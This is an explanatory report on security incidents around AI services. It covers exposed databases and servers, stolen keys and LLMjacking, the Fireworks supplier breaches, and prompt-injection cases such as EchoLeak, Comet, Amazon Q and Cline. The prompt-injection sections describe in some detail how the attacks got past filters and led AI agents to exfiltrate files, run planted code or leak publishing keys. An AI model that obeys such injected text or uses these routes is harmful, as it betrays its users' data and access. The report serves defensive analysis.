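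Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, reports that UpGuard collected about 300,000 domains that seemed to use Supabase, took the keys from their pages and asked for a table called "users". If there was no such table, the error message sometimes suggested another. UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 databases, and more than half of these databases appeared to hold personal data. It judged this mainly from column names and opened only a few databases to check. One belonged to a service for makers of adult content and held records on 65,467 users, along with more than 100,000 private messages.

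It is unclear how many of the 16,326 exposed Supabase databases were built with AI tools. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames applications made by coding agents, while Antipov says only that the exposed projects included some of these. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases. At that rate, agents could have created most of the faulty new databases even if they made no more mistakes than people do. Separate error rates for agents and people would be needed to show whether agents make more.

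Supabase turns on row protection by default for tables created in its control panel. Agents often create tables by other routes, which can bypass that default, and the application still works without the protection. This could explain why some tables are left open. Supabase has begun to address the problem by no longer opening new tables to outside requests automatically, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

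Results from other scans depend heavily on what the researcher counts as a problem. The German firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 projects built with the AI tool Lovable and stored on Supabase. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, reports that 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. A shop has to do that to display its products, so the 7,403 whose records contained email addresses are a better guide, though some of those addresses will be public contact details. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) reports a critical flaw in only 173 of the apps, or 16%. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) cites a count of 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which held sensitive corporate data.

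Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach came from a coding error, not an open server or an intruder. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed*, reports the findings of the country's data protection regulator. An employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang asked an AI tool for a program to send marketing emails in batches. On 25 April 2026 the program sent them with up to 1,000 customers' addresses visible in each message, exposing more than 95,000 addresses in all. The correct code differed by a couple of brackets. The employee had tested the program by reading its activity logs but had never looked at a test email, and no one else reviewed the work.

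The regulator attributed this to human error because the employee had not asked the tool to hide the addresses. That seems to slightly understate the tool's role, since a competent programmer would probably have hidden them without being asked. But checking a test email would have caught the mistake, whoever wrote the code.

### Why so many have no login

The clearest cause is software that ships without a login. Ollama's users have asked for a built-in one since October 2023, and some have submitted working code. The maintainers declined it, saying that Ollama should concentrate on running models and that users who need a login can put a separate program in front of it. LeakIX calls this negligence and argues that most people will never set up the second program. TechRadar attributes the exposures to users' own settings, and LeakIX itself describes people opening their servers so that another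 machine can connect. Both explanations can be true. Intruder's figures range from 0.2% for Open WebUI to about 31% for Ollama, which suggests that the program's design matters a great deal, since people in a hurry presumably install all of these programs.

A second cause is that operators copy example credentials into working systems. In September, LiteLLM's guide still showed "sk-1234", with a comment below it telling operators to replace it. Intruder also found fixed passwords in the setup files of other AI projects. A third cause is that nobody removes trial systems, as with the test account at McHire. Many of the servers Intruder found looked freshly installed, and some owners evidently believed that only their own staff could reach their servers.

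Marr mostly blames the speed of adoption. That is a reasonable guess, but a scan can't show why someone skipped a step. His best evidence is about updates. In a sample of installations of one AI tool, over 90% had serious known flaws, and a week later a newly discovered flaw affected the whole sample. Even a careful operator would struggle to keep such software up to date.

### Is AI software worse than other new software?

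Marr says that AI infrastructure is more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated. He gives no rate for the other software, and nobody seems to have published a proper comparison. That would require using the same method to find AI programs and other programs of about the same age, then comparing the share of each that works without a login.

Databases have also been left open to the internet. MongoDB once shipped with no login and accepted connections from anywhere. According to LeakIX, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms. Redis and Elasticsearch went through similar episodes before their makers changed the defaults. Such mistakes still happen outside AI. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents*, reports that the government supplier CitySourced left a database open to anyone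 with a browser. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes missing authorisation on a no-code app platform, which affected more than a million apps.

Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that Harry looked for the Chat & Ask AI flaw in other iPhone apps and found it in 103 of the 200 he tested. This is the nearest thing to a comparison, and the rate is higher than for any program in the table, but the sample is small and the result can't separate AI apps from the rest.

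However, an open AI service can give an intruder more than an open database, which usually exposes one application's data. An open gateway can provide paid access to several companies' models, its users' conversations and a way into the tools connected to it.

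## How do stolen keys and compromised suppliers lead to breaches?

Most AI services require a key, and an intruder who steals one gets much the same access as they would on a server that requires no key. Sometimes the victim has leaked the key, but in several well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, the intruder got it through a supplier.

### What a key lets someone do

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with every request to a service. The provider looks up the string, finds the matching account and charges it. A key resembles a password, but a program running unattended can't confirm a login on a phone the way a person can. Unless the owner has set limits, anyone who copies the key can use it from any computer, and the provider will treat them as the customer.

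An access token does a similar job, but it usually expires and allows only certain actions. One common kind lets one service act inside another on a user's behalf. When a sales team connects a chatbot to its customer records, the chatbot's maker receives and stores a token for those records. Anyone who steals the token can read the records without the team's passwords or phone codes, because a team member has already passed those checks.

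Owners can restrict a key to particular actions, or to particular network addresses so that a thief elsewhere can't use it. They can also replace ("rotate") the key, but this helps only if they know it has leaked and remember every program that uses it.

### Who can read a prompt

AI products involve many keys because few companies make and run all the parts themselves. Most firms can't afford to train a capable model, and running one takes expensive chips. A firm that wants to use a model with freely downloadable weights can pay an inference provider to run it. That provider may rent its machines from a cloud host. Developers who want to switch between models add a gateway, and many also pay a monitoring service to check the quality of the answers.

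Suppose a tenant of the housing association types, "The boiler is leaking. I'm away until Friday, but there's a spare key under the blue pot." The message might travel like this:

| Stop | What happens to the message | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The website saves it under the tenant's account and adds the system prompt. | The association's staff, and anyone who gets into the database |
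| Gateway | The gateway picks a model, attaches the association's key and forwards the message. It may keep a log. | The gateway's administrators, and anyone with an administrator key |
| Inference provider | The model reads the message and writes a reply. The provider may keep a copy. | Staff with access to the provider's systems, and anyone who steals their credentials |
| Cloud host | The host's machines hold the message in memory while the model runs, and any saved copies on disk. | Possibly anyone who controls the machines, depending on how the provider has protected them |

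Encryption protects the message in transit, but the application, the gateway and the inference provider must each decrypt it to process it. The tenant deals only with the association's website and has probably never heard of the other companies.

A LiteLLM gateway holds the keys for the model providers and the login details for its own database. The security company Brandefense points out that code running inside the gateway can read them all at once. The company that hosts the gateway also holds them, and Brandefense says a security incident at the hosting platform Railway in October 2026 put such keys at risk.

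Suppliers outside the route may also hold keys or customer data. In May 2026, intruders got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which monitors AI applications. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the account may have exposed the secrets that connect customers to their AI models, and that Braintrust told customers to rotate their keys. Breaches at suppliers that don't work on AI can also affect AI companies. OpenAI had to notify users after a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, although it found no sign that the intruders had reached anything outside Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

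### How LLMjacking works

LLMjacking, or running a model at someone else's expense, begins when a thief obtains a credential. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys with their code, and intruders take others from unpatched servers or from open gateways like those that accepted "sk-1234". Many thieves buy credentials instead. The security company Red Canary says stolen cloud logins typically come from brokers who harvest and sell them.

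The thief then tests the credential. A burst of real prompts might alert the owner, so some thieves use a script that checks the account's permissions without running any prompts. A deliberately malformed request can be enough, because a cloud service may return one error if the request is malformed and another if the account lacks permission. Wiz describes scripts that test one stolen credential against several AI services.

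If the account has too little access, the thief tries to get more. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who had begun switching on models the account's owner had never enabled.

The thief then resells access through a reverse proxy, a program that stands between the buyers and the stolen accounts. A buyer sends a prompt to the proxy, which attaches a stolen key, passes the prompt to the real provider and returns the answer. The thief can presumably read everything the buyers type. The buyers never see the keys, so they can't use them elsewhere, and if an owner shuts down one account, the proxy can switch to another. Sysdig says the buyers include people whom a model provider has banned and people in countries under sanctions.

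The provider sends the bill to the owner of the key, who may not notice the theft until then.

Sysdig, which sells cloud security, documented the first known campaign in May 2024. The attackers broke into a server running an old version of Laravel, a common toolkit for building websites, through a flaw that had been public since 2021. They found cloud credentials on the server and used them to try to access Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's cloud account. According to Sysdig's *LLMjacking*, the attackers targeted ten AI services, and the victim could have lost more than $46,000 a day. By September, Sysdig had raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day.

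Those were estimates of what an attack might cost. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November with Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports losses from real cases. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. Companies tend to call Mandiant after serious incidents, so these figures probably come from the more expensive cases and are a poor guide to the losses from a typical theft.

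The attackers in Google's report got in by familiar means, which Muncaster lists as leaked model keys, cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and active login sessions. Once inside, they looked for more credentials and sometimes exploited flaws in gateway software. Google also found that some groups break in while others, which it calls "LLM Mixers", pool the stolen accounts and sell access.

Some attackers steal computing power rather than access to a model. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token in April to start powerful graphics processors at the victim's expense. Google also suspects a group linked to China of running open-weight models in other people's cloud accounts, where no model provider can see the group's prompts.

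LLMjacking is hard to classify under the sorting rule. The thief usually gets in through an ordinary lapse, but the crime also requires a model, since otherwise there would be nothing to sell. "Ordinary lapse" still seems the better label, because the thief uses the model exactly as a paying customer would, and the victim suffers the same kind of loss as someone whose cloud account is used to mine cryptocurrency. The case would be mixed if the thief used the stolen access to extract the victim's data through the model or to change the model's answers to the victim's customers.

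### The Fireworks breaches

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached settings for some customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs on the customer's own tasks. The intruder could read the keys and tokens that customers had stored in those settings. Fireworks said at that point that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or prompts.

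On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruder used the host to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. By 9 November Fireworks had to report a longer list of losses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders had taken account and billing information, secrets and datasets. David adds that they had also reached incomplete model weights for a small number of customers. Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models.

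Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, was one of the customers. It ran open-weight models through Fireworks and used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on the evening of 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had at Fireworks.

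Two days after the deletion, Fireworks said customer data might be involved after all. On 8 November it confirmed which data the intruders had reached, and Notion found transcripts of its customers' AI chats in that data. Notion had to rely on its supplier to find out what it had lost. Deleting the originals could not remove copies the intruders had already made.

The breach exposed chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion says most of the chats had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from, but the contents could still reveal this, because people mention their colleagues, clients and projects in what they type. Some also paste in passwords, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had put into a chat.

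*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Fireworks had promised Notion in their contract to retain no data, so it should not have had these chats. Notion then learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". This is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' own position, reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), that its inference service keeps no data by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Fireworks may mean live traffic, while the chats for Insights were in a stored dataset, but that is a guess.

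### From one key to the next

Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in AI agents, lost data and also had malware distributed to its users. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage folder containing recordings of agents at work, which it was allowed to use for training models. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains how an attacker who got hold of that key ended up distributing the malware.

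The attacker first copied the recordings. A few contained working credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to get into several of the online tools Cursor's staff used, where they found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October they used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the store where Cursor's users get extensions. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

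The key was dangerous even though it could only read old recordings, because a coding agent's recordings can include anything the agent came across, such as a password in a settings file. Cursor says the recordings exposed the credentials of fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The few credentials in them still got the attacker into the company's tools.

Uber was a third victim. It had built a cloud environment for an AI supplier, and on 7 October somebody used the supplier's valid credentials to read data from drivers' licences there. Uber's alerts did not go off, perhaps because the activity looked like the supplier's normal work. In David's timeline, this was one day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and two days before the supplier notified Uber. An immediate warning might have prevented the loss, though a day is not much time to work out which customers are at risk.

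Uber, Cursor and Notion all trace their incidents to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder first got its internal credentials, and the way into its cloud host is also unclear. The breaches at Uber and Cursor count as ordinary lapses, since the attacker entered with a supplier's working credentials. The breach at Fireworks can't be classified yet. Someone may have reused a password or left a key in public code, or the intruder may have tricked an AI agent into revealing a key. An ordinary cause seems more likely, given how other thefts of this kind have begun, but the Fireworks case should not count as evidence that such thefts usually have ordinary causes until the company explains how the intruder got in.

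### Tokens and poisoned packages

In August 2025 intruders used stolen tokens from Drift, a sales product with dozens of AI agents, to get into its customers' systems. Drift's maker, Salesloft, announced the problem on 26 August. At first the attack seemed to affect only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce, a widely used database for sales teams. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes Mandiant's later finding that the attack extended beyond those integrations. A company with well-protected Salesforce accounts could still have lost data, because it had given Drift access. The intruders didn't need to fool Drift's AI agents, since the tokens already let them in.

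Attackers can also compromise the software that customers install. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP got malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, the free gateway. A compromised package runs the attacker's code on the machine of whoever installs it, so careful operators who update promptly may be among the first victims. LiteLLM was an attractive target because it holds so many keys.

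SiliconANGLE reports that TeamPCP has since attacked packages in three of the main public software registries and published altered copies of the connectors that link models to tools. TeamPCP's credential-stealing program hides files in folders with names such as ".claude" and ".cursor", which developers who use those products expect to see.

Attackers sometimes use an AI supplier to get into a company whose main business isn't AI. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, suffered a breach in April 2026. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reports that Vercel blamed a "small, third-party AI tool" and advised its customers to rotate their secrets.

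### How much of this is new?

The methods are mostly old. Criminals stole cloud keys to mine cryptocurrency before they could sell access to language models, and before that they poisoned software packages and broke into companies through suppliers. Nearly every step of the Cursor breach makes sense without any knowledge of language models.

What thieves steal has changed more. Access to a leading model is worth extra to someone the provider would refuse to serve, whereas a mined coin is worth the same whoever mines it. Thieves can also run up a bill much faster with a model than by mining, within hours according to Mandiant. Google expects criminals to come to prefer LLMjacking for this reason, and Sysdig already describes an industrialised market. Both companies sell protection against LLMjacking, but Mandiant's cases give the claim some support.

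Criminals now also steal companies' own models, prompts and source code to extort them. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant worked on several such cases in the second quarter of 2026, with victims in media, technology and healthcare. In one case, a group stole drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both.

Auth0, which sells login software, argues that a stolen model credential can give an attacker access to far more than a stolen cloud key can, but this depends on the key. A basic model key lets a thief run prompts and little else, whereas a powerful cloud key can give access to a company's storage, databases and models. Auth0's claim holds better for a model key tied to a company's own model, internal instructions or data.

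The number of companies holding the same text also matters. Other online services depend on long chains of suppliers too, and nobody seems to have counted whether AI products depend on more of them. But an inference provider needs the whole message and any documents the application has added to it, whereas a shop's payment company needs only the card number and the amount. Notion found that a customer can't easily check whether a supplier has kept its promise to delete the text.

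AI may also be making the theft of keys faster. SiliconANGLE describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without help. Attackers can use AI this way against organisations that run no AI themselves, but faster theft also leaves those that do run it less time to replace a leaked key.

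Google found one step in these supply-chain attacks that works only if the target uses a language model. Some of the malicious programs contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers probably hoped that a security scanner built on a language model would refuse to read further and miss the harmful code below. If that worked, the breach would be a mixed case, because the attackers would have entered through a poisoned package and used a prompt injection to get it past the scanner.

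## When is the AI model itself the way in?

Some attackers have broken in by writing a few sentences that an AI model read and acted on. Nearly all of these attacks were prompt injections, and they are the best evidence that AI has created a new kind of break-in. But prompt injection failed when Carroll and Curry tried it at McHire, and CodeWall didn't need Lilli's model to reach Lilli's database.

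### Why prompt injection works

When a tenant writes to a housing association's AI assistant, the software joins the system prompt, the repair policy, any earlier messages and the tenant's new message, in that order, into one text. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. The software can mark where the tenant's words begin, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned in training to treat the words after them differently, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to. If the tenant's message contains something phrased as an instruction, the most likely continuation may be one that carries it out.

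An injection is indirect when it arrives in an email, web page or document, like the cross-prompt injection that Microsoft's red team described. Indirect injections are usually more dangerous than ones typed into the chat, because the model acts with the victim's access and the attacker never needs to log in.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, the flaw that CodeWall exploited in Lilli, because both get a system to treat data as an instruction. But David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison misleads people about how to fix prompt injection. A programmer can stop SQL injection by using placeholders for values and allowing only field names on a fixed list, a check that Lilli lacked. An assistant that has to read whatever people send can't be restricted to a list of permitted sentences.

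Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, marking outside text more clearly or running a detector over it first. David C thinks these measures can make attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one over and over.

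David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Gavish (2026) of Google similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. These are expert judgements about current models, and someone could still design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Even a complete fix would not guarantee safety. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites because a decade of break-ins led to better defaults, but Lilli was still vulnerable to it in 2026.

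### EchoLeak and Comet

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which could let an outsider take private data from Copilot with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

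In EchoLeak, the attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee asks Copilot a question, the software may retrieve that email as relevant. The model then follows the instructions, finds something private in the text it was given and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server. The server receives the data as soon as any program requests that address. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, notes that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products, where the data was sent when the victim clicked a link. EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack because the address was for an image, which the application loaded automatically.

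Microsoft had defences against this. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes how the attack got past a classifier meant to detect injections and a filter meant to remove outside links. It then got around a rule limiting which sites could supply images by using a Microsoft Teams address that the rule allowed. So the attack needed the model to treat an email as an instruction and pick out the data, but the data left through gaps of a kind that web developers already knew. Under the sorting rule, it is a mixed case in which the AI-specific step came first.

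Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Researchers carried it out against a real product, but Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The patch did not end the problem, as Fadilpašić reported three more zero-click methods, together named ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* in December 2026. It isn't established that anyone has used them against a victim.

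Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click and type in sites where the user is already logged in. On 3 March, Zenity Labs (2026) announced a family of flaws in Comet and similar browsers. In its demonstration, the attacker sends a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asks Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent also follows those instructions, opens files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker. In a second version, the agent uses an unlocked 1Password vault, where the user's passwords are stored, to take over the whole 1Password account.

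The Decoder reports that the researchers did this without exploiting a traditional vulnerability. That is true in that they didn't need a bug in Comet's code. But ordinary browsers have long stopped web pages from reading files on a visitor's disk, and Comet in effect removed that barrier by giving one agent access to both web pages and local files.

Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* (2026) reports that Perplexity fixed the problem by blocking the agent from local file paths altogether, so the repair didn't depend on making the model harder to fool. Zenity had reported the problem on 22 October 2025 and confirmed by 13 February that the attacks no longer worked. Some protections for password managers remained optional, so users who never changed their settings went without them.

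In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. These teams are skilled and choose their own targets, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often criminals break in this way.

### A malicious prompt inside Amazon Q

In July 2025, an intruder got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers can add to the Visual Studio Code editor. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

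The intruder got in through an ordinary security lapse. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it should have had. The intruder used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automated process included that code in version 1.84.0. The extension had close to a million installations at the time. Amazon replaced the release and said a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running properly. The intruder told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's weak security.

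The model would have been involved only at the last step, carrying out the deletions. An intruder who can add code to a release could delete files with ordinary commands instead. A prompt in plain English might get past a scanner that looks for malicious code, but the intruder gained little else from using one. This is a mixed case because the model was meant to carry out the damage, but it gives little support to the idea that AI opens new ways in.

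### From an issue title to a release of Cline

The Cline case gives that idea more support. Cline makes a free coding assistant and develops it in public on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening an "issue" with a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent that used Anthropic's model Claude to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on.

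Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an outsider could get from there to Cline's publishing keys:

| Step | Did it need the model? |
|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title, which the software pastes into the agent's prompt. | Yes |
| The agent follows the instruction and installs a package that runs the attacker's code. | Yes, along with permission to run commands |
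| The code fills the project's shared cache, a store of reusable files, until GitHub discards the genuine files. It then leaves altered ones in their place. | No |
| Cline's nightly release process loads the altered files, which send the publishing keys to the attacker. | No |
| The attacker publishes a release under Cline's name. | No |

Khan tested the first two steps on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted code every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up by email and direct message over the next five weeks without getting a useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

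By then somebody else had probably used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed an instruction Khan had left visible in a public test project. Khan had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind his cache-tampering tool can cause.

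Cline then made an ordinary mistake. Its *Post-mortem* (2026) says that when it replaced its keys, it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the key Cline had failed to delete to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity.

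The harm was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the release didn't set up or start its background process. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter making a point. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic by hiding a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code). That is old-fashioned command injection, which doesn't need an AI model. The intruder seems to have treated the two techniques as interchangeable.

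SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder stole the key. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw but does not say that this one did it. Still, the planted issue, the failures a few days later and the use of the key are consistent with one another, and prompt injection is the most likely entry point.

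If so, the Cline breach is a mixed case in which the model was the way in. Khan and Cline both say the individual techniques were old, and Cline adds that the combination was new. Khan points out that an outsider who wanted to run code in a project's release machinery previously had to get a contribution into the project, take over a maintainer's account or find a weakness in the build process. With the agent in place, they only had to file a bug report.

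### Injected text on the open web

The Cline intruder wrote an injection for one target, but other people leave instructions on web pages for any model that reads them. Researchers can count the instructions left on public pages. On 23 April 2026, Google published a sweep of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model sort the results by purpose and checked the remaining cases by hand.

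Google found mostly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One prank was an instruction for any assistant reading the page to change its tone. A few pages contained attempts to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the rise could come from a small number of pages.

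For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Results from two indexes of internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half tried to disrupt the model, usually by telling it to produce nonsense. Thousands of others were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots by asking for a telltale word. Only 13 tried to extract data, and nine of those asked only for the system prompt.

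The group then gave 100 of these injections to 13 models that were supposed to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that would have shown the instruction was hidden. Commercial models of undisclosed size followed the instruction in 0.6% of runs. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

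These low rates apply to crude injections and a harmless task. The group didn't test agents with tools, and a model that can run commands can do much more damage than one that summarises a page. The searches also covered only public web pages and known English phrases. The EchoLeak injection arrived in an email, the Comet one in a calendar invitation and the Cline one in an issue title. A serious attacker has little reason to publish an instruction for everyone when they can send it to one victim.

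There are some signs that criminals are interested in prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals developing injection tools and advertising them on closed forums. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported on the same trade in August. These advertisements are evidence that the sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work.

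Injected text can also come from a company the user trusts. In December 2026 a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages written for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages contained requests for the agent to send back the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions, among other things. Alibaba Cloud said this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning prompts. The developer's agent didn't send the information, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. But a filter that trusts text from known suppliers would have let these messages through.

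### Poisoning, inversion, extraction and adversarial examples

Researchers have studied four other AI-specific attacks for longer than they have studied prompt injection. Attackers have used at least three of them outside the laboratory in some form, though rarely to break into a system.

To poison a model, an attacker has to get material into its training data, though it may take less material than people assumed. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. About the same number worked on models of very different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Spammers have tried a simpler form of poisoning for years. Google said in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam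 filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. They wanted their messages delivered and gained no access to anyone's data. There seems to be no public case of an intruder getting into an AI system through poisoned training data.

Model inversion needs repeated access to a model and often the confidence scores it attaches to its answers. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used such scores to reconstruct recognisable faces from a facial recognition model. A related attack gets a language model to repeat text it has memorised. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered thousands of passages of its training data, including people's contact details. No criminal is publicly known to have used either attack, probably because databases are easier to steal from. Anyone who could read Chat & Ask AI's database had complete and accurate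 conversations, while inversion only approximates what the model retained.

Model extraction means asking a model many questions and training a copy on the answers. It requires many paid or fraudulent accounts, and of the four attacks it has the best-documented use outside research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This method is clearly AI-specific, and the accounts were unauthorised, but the accused companies asked questions much as a customer would and copied the model's abilities rather than taking other customers' data. An intruder who wants the model itself can also steal the weights from a server, as somebody partly did at Fireworks.

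An attacker using adversarial examples needs a way to submit altered inputs and, usually, feedback on which ones work. The clearest criminal use is the altered logos on phishing pages, which got past a filter but did not give access to an account. A fraud in China came closer to a breach. From 2018, two people bought photographs of strangers' faces, turned them into video and used modified phones to feed it to the facial recognition check on a government tax system. MITRE, a US research organisation that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI, says they collected about $77 million through false invoices. They fooled the model that checked faces at login by using forged faces rather than the subtle mathematical changes that researchers had studied.

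### Too many permissions, or text the model has to read?

People who accept all these cases still disagree about whether they are a new kind of breach. One side says injection attacks do serious harm only when somebody has given the model too much power, which is an old design error. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that prepares other programs to run) that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output in the file, which overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it had used its own authority to carry out somebody else's request.

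Restricting what a model can access and do can limit the harm if someone fools it. Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, so designers should avoid putting all three together. David C passes on a simpler rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Zenity Labs, which found the Comet flaws, also includes limits on permissions among its recommended remedies.

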